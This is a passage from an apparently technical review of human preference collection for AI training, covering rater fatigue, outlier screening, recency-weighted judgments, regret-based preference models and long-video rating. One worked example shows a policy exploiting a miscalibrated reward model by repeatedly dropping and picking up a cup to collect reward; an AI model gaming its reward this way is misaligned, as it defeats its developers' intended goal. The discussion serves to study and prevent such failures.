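These findings may be consistent if the type of task matters more than the time spent on it. A rater whose attention wanders for a minute can still score blur correctly, because it affects every second of the video, but may miss a failed command that takes up one line of a transcript. Each clip or spoken answer also gives raters a fresh start and a reason to respond, whereas someone reading a long trajectory may only read for 20 minutes. This is a guess, because no study here has compared the two kinds of task with the same raters.

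### Weeks of work

Raters for AI training may do the same task for weeks. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, expected crowd workers to get worse over such periods and found almost no change. They analysed about nine million contributions by people who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' answers. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy changed as follows between the start and the end of their time on the job:

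| Task | Start | End |
|---|---:|---:|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The image descriptions did become a little more repetitive, with the share of unique two-word phrases falling from 82.4% to 78.4%. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues varied the standard for accepting work. Workers didn't lower their effort when the standard was low, and those who fell below a high standard tended to leave.

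This null result is convincing for the jobs studied, but those jobs took three or four minutes each and workers could stop whenever they liked. People who got tired or bored could leave before their accuracy fell, and the table excludes anyone who left early. The figures also cover each worker's whole time on the job, so averaging could hide a dip at the end of each day.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, report on three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven main batches over about ten weeks. Agreement between the students fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance and is 1 when raters always agree. Two of the students also gave longer runs of the same label as time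 went on, a possible sign of boredom.

Agreement was much higher when the students labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within the same minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The researchers suggest that exams and deadlines led the students to spread out the later batches. But the later batches had both longer gaps and more time for standards to drift, so the two effects are hard to separate. The near-perfect agreement within a minute might also mean that the students were sitting together and talking.

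### Fatigue in preference collection for AI

There seem to be few direct measurements of fatigue among people who compare AI outputs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found that most public evidence of strain concerns workers who screen harmful content, and that direct evidence about preference ranking "remains limited". Companies rarely publish how long each rater had been working or what the rater had just seen, so outsiders can't check whether judgments get worse.

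*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports some of the few published figures. Fifteen professionals, split into three groups of five, compared chatbot answers, and each group used a different format to record its judgments. Quality reportedly fell by 0.08 per hour with a simple choice, 0.06 with a five-point scale, and 0.03 with sliders for support and opposition. But the paper doesn't clearly define its quality measure, so these declines could be serious or trivial. With five people per group, a few individuals could also account for the differences between the formats.

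*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) measured how demanding comparisons were for ten adults with paralysis, who watched videos of a kitchen robot and compared its possible settings. A full set required 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Participants had completed about 41 by then. Describing their preferences in their own words took about six minutes and felt much less demanding. The study shows that half an hour of comparisons can exhaust some people, but the researchers didn't test whether participants' later choices were worse.

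*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studied feedback tools in sessions of about 35 minutes, in which participants gave feedback for 21 minutes, in three-minute rounds. Participants spent about two hours on the study in total. Comparing the first rounds with the last would be an easy way to look for fatigue in data like these.

### Detecting unreliable raters

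Experimenters usually detect unreliable raters by comparing their answers with other people's answers, their own earlier answers, or known correct answers. These checks work best with many short items. They can easily miss a rater who starts a long item carefully but stops paying attention near the end.

ITU's main rule, for methods other than SSCQE, begins with the spread of scores for each clip. Experimenters calculate the mean, the standard deviation and the kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread comes from extreme scores. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, any score at least two standard deviations from the mean counts as an outlier. Otherwise, the limit is √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations. Experimenters remove a rater if both of these are true:

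- More than 5% of the rater's scores are outliers.
- The outliers are fairly balanced, meaning that the difference between the numbers of high and low ones is less than 30% of their total.

The rule would remove a rater with four high outliers and four low ones in 100 scores. It would keep a rater with eight low outliers and no high ones, because it is meant to catch erratic raters and not strict ones. But it will also never remove raters whose only mistake is overlooking faults, because their errors are all scores that are too high.

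The rule also needs a fairly large panel. With only five scores for an item, even the most extreme one can't be more than 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, so no rater can be an outlier. Five annotators rated each video in *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for example. ITU recommends at least 15 raters, and restricts the rule to small groups (e.g. fewer than 20) of non-experts.

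For SSCQE, experimenters apply a similar test to short windows of the slider curve, such as ten seconds. They remove raters whose scores are unusually high in more than 20% of windows or unusually low in more than 20%. They then adjust the scores so that all raters have the same average, and remove anyone with more than 10% outliers, again only if the high and low outliers are fairly balanced.

This is the only ITU check that covers ratings within a long item, but it can miss a lapse near the end. If a rater ignores the last four minutes of a 24-minute programme and leaves the slider too high, at most 17% of the windows will be wrong, which is below the 20% limit. The rater would probably pass the second test too, because the errors all go in the same direction. That test is more likely to catch a rater whose neglected slider is sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

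A simpler screening method is to correlate each rater's scores with the group's average scores and remove anyone whose correlation is too low. The cut-off is either one standard deviation below the raters' average correlation or a fixed value, whichever is lower. The fixed value is 0.85 for DSCQS and SAMVIQ, and 0.7 for single clips and degradation rating. Each rater gets one correlation for the whole test, so careful early scores can hide careless late ones. Raters who all miss the same late fault can also pass, because their scores still agree.

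ITU also describes a method that keeps every rater but gives inconsistent ones less weight. Software repeatedly estimates each clip's true quality and each rater's bias and inconsistency. A rater whose scores vary twice as much as another's gets a quarter of the weight. But the software estimates only one inconsistency value per rater, so if fatigue makes a rater inconsistent, the scores they gave while fresh also lose weight.

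Five repeated items are too few to identify a careless rater, because even conscientious people often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated earlier comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If that rate is typical, about 19% of ordinary raters would agree with themselves on two or fewer of five repeats, compared with 50% of people who guess. A rater who gets tired at the same point each time could also miss the same fault twice and appear consistent.

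Catch trials are items with a known answer. Cheng and colleagues made 5% of their video pairs catch trials and discarded all the data from anyone who failed. Catch trials are harder to write for preferences because, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) explains, there is often no agreed right answer. One option can be made clearly bad, but a rater may notice that in the first few seconds and pass without watching the rest. The only flaw therefore has to come late to catch a rater whose attention fades.

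A minimum viewing time stops raters from answering before they could have seen the whole item, but it can't detect a late lapse in attention, because the video keeps playing when the rater looks away. Speed is also an unreliable sign of carelessness. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people took an average of 31.7 seconds to choose between the first pair of social media posts and 13.2 seconds for the fifteenth. The researchers attribute the drop to growing familiarity with the task. Abdulmumin and colleagues' students also got faster, but their speed had no meaningful association with agreement.

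Screening can change the overall result as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing preference data. This reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. The inconsistent annotators must have leaned in a particular direction, since random answers would have mostly cancelled out.

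### Forty minutes for one comparison

Suppose a rater needs 20 minutes to judge one agent trajectory. Comparing two takes 40 minutes, so even one comparison exceeds ITU's half-hour limit. A 90-minute session has room for two comparisons. The exam raters' best schedule, with three two-hour sessions, would allow nine comparisons a day.

At that rate, the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues' raters could make in under an hour would take 467 hours, or 78 days of work for one person. ITU's precautions would also take much more time. Discarding the first five comparisons would discard three hours and 20 minutes of each rater's work. If 5% of the comparisons were catch trials, a rater would see one about every 13 hours.

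Twenty minutes isn't very long for this work. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 agents whose trajectories average 145 recorded events. A rater who read a trajectory of that length in 20 minutes would have about eight seconds per event. The rater would have just over three seconds per event for the agent with the longest trajectories, which average 356 events.

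The rater could take a break between the two trajectories, which would keep each sitting under half an hour. But the rater would then have to remember the first trajectory through the break or rely on notes. Scoring each trajectory separately avoids this, but loses the consistency that led Christiano and colleagues to choose comparisons. Whichever method developers use, they should vary which trajectory comes first, so that raters aren't always more tired when they review the same one.

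None of these arrangements prevents raters from paying less attention to the end of a trajectory. If the vigilance findings apply, more than half of the decline in attention happens in the first twenty minutes, even for a rater who reads only one trajectory. Spreading the lapses in attention more evenly across the trajectory would require breaks within it or different starting points for different raters.

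## What does a reward model learn when raters weight moments unequally?

If raters give extra weight to the end of a clip but the reward model is fitted as if they weighted every moment equally, the model overvalues whatever tends to come last. Cutting clips at varied points can cancel much of this error, but collecting more answers can't. The extra weight may be reasonable, because the end of a clip is often the best clue to what happens next, and a rater who favours a good ending may be making a sensible forecast. Raters who overweight the ending and raters who forecast from it often make the same choices, but the two cases call for different corrections.

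### When the rater disagrees with the sum

The usual formula adds up the rewards in a segment. To describe a rater who favours some moments over others, it needs a weight *w* for each position *t* in the segment:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t w_t\, r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t w_t\, r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t w_t\, r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

With every weight set to 1, this is the partial-return model. Suppose clip 1 has rewards of 3, 1 and 1, and clip 2 has rewards of 1, 1 and 2. A rater with a strong recency effect might weight the three steps 0.25, 0.5 and 1:

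| Weights | Total for clip 1 | Total for clip 2 | Chance that the rater prefers clip 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 4 | 73% |
| 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 38% |

In the second row, clip 1's total is 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1. Each moment has the same value in both rows, but the second rater usually picks the clip with the lower unweighted sum.

These weights are plausible. They halve with each step back from the end, and the weights Hamberg and de Ridder fitted to television ratings halved every 18 seconds. Three 18-second scenes would therefore get roughly these weights, ignoring the extra influence of bad moments.

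### What the reward model makes of it

An unweighted reward model can fit the rater's choices only by changing the rewards. The rewards it learns depend on whether the same kind of moment appears at different positions in the clips.

Suppose every clip starts at the beginning of the task, with opening moves always first and closing moves always last. With enough different clips, the reward model can then fit the rater's judgments perfectly by building the weights into the rewards. It learns 0.75, 0.5 and 1 for clip 1, and 0.25, 0.5 and 2 for clip 2. A policy trained on these rewards would give up as many as four points at the start to gain one at the end.

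Now suppose software cuts the clips at random points, so any moment is equally likely to come first, second or third. Its average weight is then (0.25 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or about 0.58, wherever it happened in the trajectory. If the surrounding moments also vary independently, the reward model learns roughly 0.58 times the true rewards. It gives clip 1 a total of 2.9 and clip 2 a total of 2.3, so it predicts a 64% chance that the rater prefers clip 1. The model is less confident than it should be, but it ranks the clips correctly and treats the rater's frequent choice of clip 2 as noise.

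This averaging fails near the ends of a trajectory. If a trajectory has five steps and each clip covers three of them, the first step can only ever open a clip and the last can only ever close one:

| Step in the trajectory | Possible positions in a clip | Average weight |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | First | 0.25 |
| 2 | First or second | 0.38 |
| 3 | Any | 0.58 |
| 4 | Second or third | 0.75 |
| 5 | Third | 1 |

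In a trajectory of 1,000 steps, three-step clips would cause this problem only for the first two and last two steps. But if the rater judges whole trajectories, there is no averaging, so the error is largest for the long outputs that raters find hardest to remember.

The reward model can also go wrong if the same moments always follow one another. Suppose each clip has two steps, which the rater weights 0.5 and 1. A robot loses 2 points when it drops a cup and gains 2 when it picks the cup up on the next step. All other steps are worth 0, so dropping the cup and picking it up cancel out. The rater compares three kinds of clip with an uneventful one:

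| Clip | Rater's weighted total | Chance of beating the uneventful clip |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary step, then drop | −2 | 12% |
| Drop, then pick up | 1 | 73% |
| Pick up, then ordinary step | 1 | 73% |

If the three kinds are equally common, the unweighted rewards that best fit these choices are about −1.2 for the drop and +1.7 for the pick-up. These sum to about +0.5, so the policy could collect reward by repeatedly dropping the cup and picking it up. The clips came from every possible position, but the drop was always followed by the pick-up.

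Fresh comparisons would help here, as they did in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment. Once the robot started repeating the trick, some clips would show a pick-up followed by another drop, and the rater would give those a total of −1.

Many real faults also tend to occur at a particular stage. Generated videos drift as they go on, so blur mostly appears late. In the failed agent runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error typically came well before the first visible symptom. If raters judge whole runs and give more weight to the end, the reward model will penalise the symptom too heavily and the mistake that caused it too lightly.

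### Why more answers don't fix it

Collecting more answers reduces only random error. For the first pair of clips, the true difference in reward between clip 1 and clip 2 is +1. If a developer collects 100 answers about this pair, the estimated difference will typically fall within about 0.2 of −0.5. With 10,000 answers, it will typically fall within about 0.02 of −0.5, so the extra answers only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

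Even with a perfect rater, judgments of whole clips leave the rewards of single steps uncertain. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out that training determines only the sum of the step scores in each segment, and many different sets of scores give the same sum. To match the biased rater, the reward model could lower the score for the opening of clip 1, raise the score for the ending of clip 2, or spread the change over all six steps. The policy then learns from the individual step scores, which the rater never judged.

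One solution is to train the policy on scores for whole segments, which avoids relying on unreliable step scores. This worked better than existing methods on simulated robots, where the labels came from a program with access to measures such as the true rewards. It can't correct a short-sighted rater, though, because the error is already in the rater's judgment of the segment.

Knox and colleagues describe another ambiguity that more answers can't resolve. Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length, because both totals rise by the same amount. But it can change the best policy. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, it should get there quickly. If the reward model adds 2 to every step, the agent gains 1 point per step and should never reach the goal. Developers often avoid this problem by making every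 run the same length, which is hard when the agent decides when a task is finished.

Collecting answers about varied clips is more useful than collecting more answers about similar ones. Developers could cut clips at different points, use clips of different lengths, and include trajectories in which a mistake isn't always followed by the same recovery.

### A good ending as a forecast

Favouring the ending of a clip can be correct, although the discussion so far assumes it is a mistake. A clip usually comes from a longer trajectory, and a developer wants a policy that also does well after the clip ends. The last step shows the situation the agent has reached. If it shows everything relevant about that situation, earlier steps don't help predict what comes next. A rater who cares about the whole task should therefore count the rewards from every step, plus what the final situation makes possible.

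Clip 1 ends with a reward of 1 and clip 2 with a reward of 2. If each agent keeps earning at its final rate, the totals are equal after one more step (6 each), and clip 2 is ahead after two (8 to 7). A rater might prefer clip 2 because they expect this to happen. If they expect clip 2's agent to earn 1.5 points more than clip 1's after the clips end, they have a 38% chance of choosing clip 1, the same as the rater with unequal weights.

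The same reasoning applies to generated video. If developers plan to extend a 30-second clip to several minutes, the last five seconds are a better guide to the quality of the extension than the first five, because drift accumulates. A rater who knows this should mark down a clip that ends badly, even if most of it looked perfect.

The regret model of Knox and colleagues makes this idea precise. A state is the situation the agent is in, and its value, *V\**, is the most reward an agent could expect to collect from that point on. If actions have predictable results, a segment's regret is

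$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

This is the value available at the start, minus what the agent collected and what it could still collect. A segment in which every action was the best available has a regret of 0. The rater tends to choose the segment with less regret:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\text{regret}(\sigma^1) - \text{regret}(\sigma^2)}}$$

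Suppose two delivery vans each start four steps from their destination and lose 1 point per step. One takes two steps towards the destination and the other takes two steps away. Both segments total −2, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will be evenly split. The first van has a regret of 0 because it wasted no steps. The second has a regret of 4 because it is now six steps away when it could have been two. The regret model predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the first van.

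Knox and colleagues also describe clips of two cars near a brick wall. One car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. The other nearly crashes but escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within a clip, so the partial-return model gives a higher score to the clip of the car that is about to crash.

When actions have uncertain results, regret measures the quality of the decision and excludes luck. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that raters may not always judge this way, and that the model relies on the assumption that people can recognise good behaviour. This assumption is least plausible when the task is long or specialised.

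### What people chose in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who learned a game in which a van moves around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants played the game, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Removing participants who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

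The regret model predicted these choices better than the partial-return model did. Its average loss, calculated as in reward model training, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the option the person chose, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The improvement was consistent, but both models left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

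In a second, more informative test, Knox and colleagues took pairs of segments whose sums differed by the same amount and checked whether people still preferred the segment that improved the van's position more. They did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, so they were responding to something other than the sum.

Recency alone doesn't easily explain this result. If two vans pay $1 for every move, their rewards are identical at every step, so any set of time weights gives them the same score. Recency could explain the result if people ignored the prices and scored each moment by how close the van was to its destination, because extra weight on the last moment would then favour the van that ended nearer.

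The regret model was also more useful for training. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with the largest sets of human preferences, but the regret model did so more often with small sets of about 18 to 90 preferences.

### Later versions of the idea

Under the regret model, raters would need to know the best possible behaviour to judge how far a segment falls short of it. *SP3O* objects that this is too demanding and instead assumes that raters estimate how well the policy they are watching will go on to perform. Its formula sums the rewards before the last step and a noisy estimate of the rewards from the last step onwards. A rater would therefore prefer a robot moving towards its goal to one moving away, even if their average distance from the goal was the same.

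This seems more realistic for a long agent trajectory. Few raters could work out the ideal way to build a website in an unfamiliar code repository, but many could guess whether the agent was about to finish or get stuck.

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to written reasoning. They argue that people judge an unfinished argument by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead. Readers can therefore prefer an incomplete proof on a promising path to one that has made more visible progress towards a dead end. The preference may reverse if they expect the promising path to fail.

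Their training method improved results on mathematical reasoning tests and human preference data. This shows that the assumption is useful, but not that raters think this way, because the method could have improved results for other reasons. Support for their psychological claim comes mostly from earlier research on how people imagine alternatives to real events.

It matters which explanation is right. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that an ordinary summed-reward model trained on regret-based choices learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one available, rather than the true reward. A policy that maximises this quantity is still optimal for the original task, so the wrong assumption does little harm. If raters instead have a recency effect, an ordinary reward model can teach the policy to sacrifice good beginnings for good endings. But correcting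 for recency when raters were making forecasts discards useful information.

### An experiment to separate recency from forecasting

The delivery game might be used to tell the two apart by keeping the clips the same and changing what happens afterwards. Participants would first learn what each event pays, as they did in the original study. They would then compare a van that earns $3, $1 and $1 with one that earns $1, $1 and $2, both starting from the same place.

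Half of the participants would know that the game ends there and that nothing carries over. The other half would know that each van receives its last payment twice more, whatever it does. The predicted share of people who choose the first van is:

| How people judge | Game ends | Last payment repeats twice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sum of the clip, equal weights | 73% | 73% |
| Sum of the clip, with recency | 38% | 38% |
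| Regret | 73% | 27% |
| Recency and a forecast together | 38% | 8% |

The left-hand column tests for recency, because raters have no future to forecast. Knox and colleagues show that the regret model and the partial-return model make the same predictions when two segments start in the same state and both end the task, if actions have predictable results. The difference between the columns tests for forecasting, because a recency effect shouldn't depend on what happens after the clip.

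The exact percentages depend on how consistent people are, but a majority should switch from one van to the other. Even 50 people per group would probably be enough to show this. Three payments in three seconds give people almost nothing to forget, so to test memory as well, the experimenters could stretch each payment into a 20-second scene.

People may forecast out of habit even when they know that the game is over, and this would look like recency. To test this, researchers could show another group all the payments on screen when they answer. If the preference for the second van disappeared in that group, poor memory would be a better explanation than habit.

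The wording of the question could also determine the result. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit one model or the other. People followed the intended model closely when the researchers showed them each segment's sum or regret, or trained them to judge by it. Changing only the question had a significant effect for some models in some settings. People can evidently judge either way, so the experiment should use the instructions raters get in real data collection.

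Raters' judgments can also depart from the sum of rewards for reasons unrelated to time. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot behaviour, with each segment's total reward displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This is a small illustration rather than a measurement, but it shows why an experiment needs rewards that participants have learned and accepted.

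### Short clips or whole trajectories?

Until somebody runs such an experiment, developers can choose between short clips and whole trajectories, which have different problems. Short clips cut at varied points mostly average out a recency effect, but each clip ends partway through the activity, so raters may judge it by what they expect to happen next. If the task is finished, a whole trajectory leaves raters nothing to predict, but they have to remember all of it, and the reward model learns any recency effect without that averaging.

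The whole-trajectory experiments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* don't reveal that drawback, because their labels came from a formula that sums the rewards with the same weights the reward model uses.

*SP3O* also finds, for somewhat different reasons, that segments should be neither too short nor too long. This result comes from its analysis and is supported by a small experiment. Its formula gives the forecast less weight as the segment gets longer, so forecast errors do less damage. But the analysis doesn't account for raters forgetting or losing concentration, which would probably make the best length shorter.

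### Should the target be the sum or the verdict?

If experiments confirmed that raters favour endings even with no future at stake, developers would have to decide whether to correct for this. The worked examples above treat the sum as the truth and the rater's answer as a distortion of it, but that assumption needs an argument.

The argument for summing over moments is strongest when someone experiences them. Most people in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the trial with more total pain. A system trained on those choices would learn to add mild pain to the end of a painful procedure. The choices are therefore a poor training target if what matters is how much people suffer.

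The argument for an overall verdict is strongest when the moments depend on one another. A mystery film may be good because its last scene makes sense of the earlier ones, and the same scenes in another order would be worse. The coding agent's web pages were tidy at every step but ended up useless because they were in the wrong folder. Adding up separate scores for each step would miss this, whatever the weights.

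Knox and colleagues' "normative" analysis addresses a different question: which way of choosing would give a reward model the most information about the best policy. They prove that regret does better than partial return.

One of their examples compares a safe action worth 0 with a gamble that has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is slightly better on average, but it would be slightly worse if the prize were 9. Whether the prize is 11 or 9, a perfectly consistent rater who compares sums would rank a win above the safe action and a loss below it, so no number of such answers would show whether to gamble. A rater who judges by regret would prefer the gamble, win or lose, when the prize is 11, and the safe action when it is 9.

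This is a good reason to ask raters about decisions instead of outcomes. But the proof assumes that the right goal is a sum of rewards over time, so it can't show that this is the right goal.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a reward. If a step's score can depend on everything before it, the last step's score can include a judgment of the whole trajectory, and the scores can add up to that judgment. Adding scores is therefore restrictive only when each moment is scored without regard to the others.

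It is more practical to distinguish a rater's first answer from a considered one. A developer could show raters a timeline of what they watched, replay an early fault, and ask whether they want to change their answer. If they do, the first answer probably reflected a lapse of memory or attention, and it makes sense to correct it. If they still prefer the clip with the better ending, that preference is harder to dismiss. The display can also affect the answer, since Liersch and McKenzie found that people judge the same episode differently when they see it as a graph instead of a list. But an answer that stays the same across several displays is more likely to reflect what the rater wants.

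For agents that write code or documents, the considered verdict seems the better target, because users mostly care about the finished work. Steps still matter if they waste money or cause damage, and a careful rater can account for this. For picture quality, an average of moment-by-moment ratings is more defensible, because blur spoils each minute in which it appears. Neither argument supports training on a hurried first impression of a long recording.

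### Simulating short-sighted raters

Researchers can simulate raters who favour endings to test which training methods still work well with them. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a set of tests built around six simulated raters, one perfect and five with a single flaw each. The "myopic" rater gives the last step a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by 0.9 for each step back. Of the other four flawed raters, one answers partly at random, one makes occasional mistakes, one skips pairs in which neither segment is good, and one calls close pairs a tie.

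With a factor of 0.9, the weight halves about every seven steps back from the end. In a 25-step segment, the first step has only 8% of the weight of the last, and the last seven steps have 56% of the total. Lee and colleagues chose this factor for their tests, and acknowledge that the rater flaws they tested may all differ somewhat from those of real people.

They trained simulated robots to walk and to handle objects, using reward models that had no information about each rater's flaw. In their summary of the results, they blame random answers and mistakes for poor performance and don't list short-sightedness among the main problems. This would be expected if using clips from varied points in long runs averages out the effect. The result gives little reason to think short-sightedness is harmless when raters judge whole trajectories.

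*To Go Far, Go Together* uses the same factor of 0.9 with 25-step segments, but applies all five flaws at once, including a 10% chance of reversing each answer. Its method still outperforms the competing methods with these noisy labels. The results don't show how much harm the short-sightedness did, because the flaws were never tested separately. Neither set of experiments used real raters.

### Learning the weights

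A developer who knows a rater's weights can correct for them by including them in the formula that predicts the rater's choices while the reward model is being trained. The policy then trains on the unweighted rewards. In the opening example, a reward model that uses weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 can keep the true rewards of 3, 1 and 1 for clip 1 and 1, 1 and 2 for clip 2, and still predict that the rater will choose clip 2. The policy would then learn that clip 1 is better.

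The weights are difficult to estimate. If a moment always comes first, a reward of 3 with a weight of 0.25 leads to the same choices as a reward of 0.75 with a weight of 1. The developer can distinguish the two only by using moments that appear in several positions. Varying the clip boundaries provides such moments, so it helps the developer estimate the weights as well as average them out.

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gets the weights from a demonstration instead. The method compares each step of a segment with the most similar step in an expert's successful attempt. The closer the match, the more weight the step gets, and the weights in a segment add up to 1. The idea is that people's preferences depend on a few decisive moments, which are likely to resemble something the expert did.

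An ordinary reward model gave nearly the same score to every step of a segment. In one task, more than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ordinary model scored most steps between 0.4 and 0.5. The weighted model's scores followed the true pattern much more closely. With 200 simulated preferences and one demonstration, robots trained with the weighted model closed a box in 41% of attempts, compared with 2% for the ordinary model. On an easier task, pulling a lever, both succeeded more than 95% of the time.

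Gao and colleagues also tested the method on real raters, who gave 200 preferences for each of two tasks:

| Method | Sweeping an object into a hole | Closing a box |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weights from an expert demonstration | 70% | 56% |
| Preference Transformer, which learns from preferences alone | 39% | 19% |
| D-REX, which adds artificial comparisons with the demonstration | 40% | 2% |

This is encouraging, although the human test didn't include the ordinary unweighted model. It also doesn't show that the weights match how the raters judged. The weights measure how much a step resembles expert behaviour, and a rater who favours endings might give most weight to different steps. If the decisive moment comes early and the rater has forgotten it, weighting it heavily would mislead the reward model, because the rater's choice didn't depend on it.

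### Rewards that depend on history

Weights based only on time can't represent everything raters do. In a peak effect, a moment's weight depends on how bad it is compared with the rest, regardless of when it happens. A contradiction between two chatbot replies depends on both of them. To handle such cases, a reward model needs some memory of earlier moments.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add that memory as a hidden state, *h*, which the model updates at every step:

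$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

*G* is the rating of the whole trajectory, *R* is the reward for one step, and δ is the rule for updating the memory *h*. *G* is still a sum of step rewards, but the same action can get different rewards depending on what came before it. For a rater who judges only by the worst moment, *h* could store the value of the worst moment so far, and each step's reward would be the change in that value.

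In one task from Early and colleagues, an agent earns points in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, but its current position doesn't show whether it has. In another, the agent loses points in the treasure zone for the first 50 steps and earns them there afterwards. A neural network with a memory learned to reconstruct these rewards from scores for whole trajectories. Early and colleagues also gave the policy access to the learned memory, since an agent can't follow a rule about the key without a record of whether it has one. These agents did as well as, and sometimes better than, agents given the true hidden information.

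All the scores came from programs, so these experiments show only that the method can recover a history-dependent rule from consistent scores. They don't test whether it can learn one from people who are inconsistent or forgetful. The hidden states in the tasks also needed at most two numbers, far fewer than a model would need to track every claim in a long conversation.

Early and colleagues note that a dependence on history may come from a bias, such as the peak-end rule, or from a sensible preference that the description of each step leaves out. A drawback of their model's flexibility is that it would learn either one. If its memory tracked how far the trajectory had run, it could reproduce a recency effect exactly, and the policy would then learn to perform best near the end. If a model uses fixed time weights, a developer can remove them before training the policy. A history-dependent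 model mixes the weights with the rest of what it learns, so the developer has to decide which judgments to trust before training it.

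## How are preferences over long generated videos collected?

Researchers comparing generated videos that last a minute or more often show raters only part of each one, and the choice of part can determine which video raters prefer. Video reward models seem to be trained mostly on clips short enough for raters to easily watch in full.

### Seconds of training data, minutes of video

*FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) built a dataset from two existing collections of human preferences. Its 29,348 videos came from more than 20 generators. Their median length was 3.3 seconds, and most lasted between one and six seconds. AI models produced the dataset's new scores, but the video lengths give a good idea of how long the videos that people rated in the original collections were.

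Videos can be equally short when a generator is trained against a reward model. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had people label 250,000 videos, fitted a reward model to the labels, and used it to train a generator. During that training, the generator made four-second videos, each with 32 frames at eight frames a second.

In *Echo-Infinity*, Bian, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran their generator for 24 hours and produced more than 1.3 million frames, but they collected human votes only on videos of 30 and 240 seconds.

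Short clips can hide large differences between generators. In *Clean Forcing*, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) used software to score the image quality of 50-second videos, both over the first 10 seconds and over the full length. The generators Causal Forcing and SkyReels-V2 scored similarly over the first 10 seconds (63.9 and 62.5), but over all 50 seconds Causal Forcing fell to 52.0 while SkyReels-V2 scored 61.5. Someone who compared only the first 10 seconds would have had no reason to prefer SkyReels-V2 for its image quality.

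Training data made up of three-second clips probably contains few examples of quality declining over time. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset, most visual quality scores were near the top of the scale, which they attribute to current generators making few obvious errors. But generators may make more of these errors a minute into a video than in the first few seconds.

### What raters have to watch

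Three studies from 2026 collected votes on longer videos in different ways. All three did so to compare generators, not to train a reward model, but anyone collecting training data would face the same choices.

Bian and colleagues asked 30 video-generation researchers to pick the best of five videos made from the same prompt. Each person did this for 50 prompts at each video length. They had to watch the 30-second videos in full. For the 240-second videos, they had to watch the first 10 seconds, the last 10 seconds, and at least 40 seconds of their own choosing from the middle.

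Watching five four-minute videos in full takes 20 minutes per vote, or nearly 17 hours for 50 votes. The shorter viewing rule cuts this to five minutes per vote, or a little over four hours in total.

Wang and colleagues showed raters only seconds 40 to 50 of each 50-second video, because drift is easiest to see there. Their 33 raters each judged 15 pairs, including two catch trials, in about 10 minutes. The researchers warn against reading the results as preferences between whole videos.

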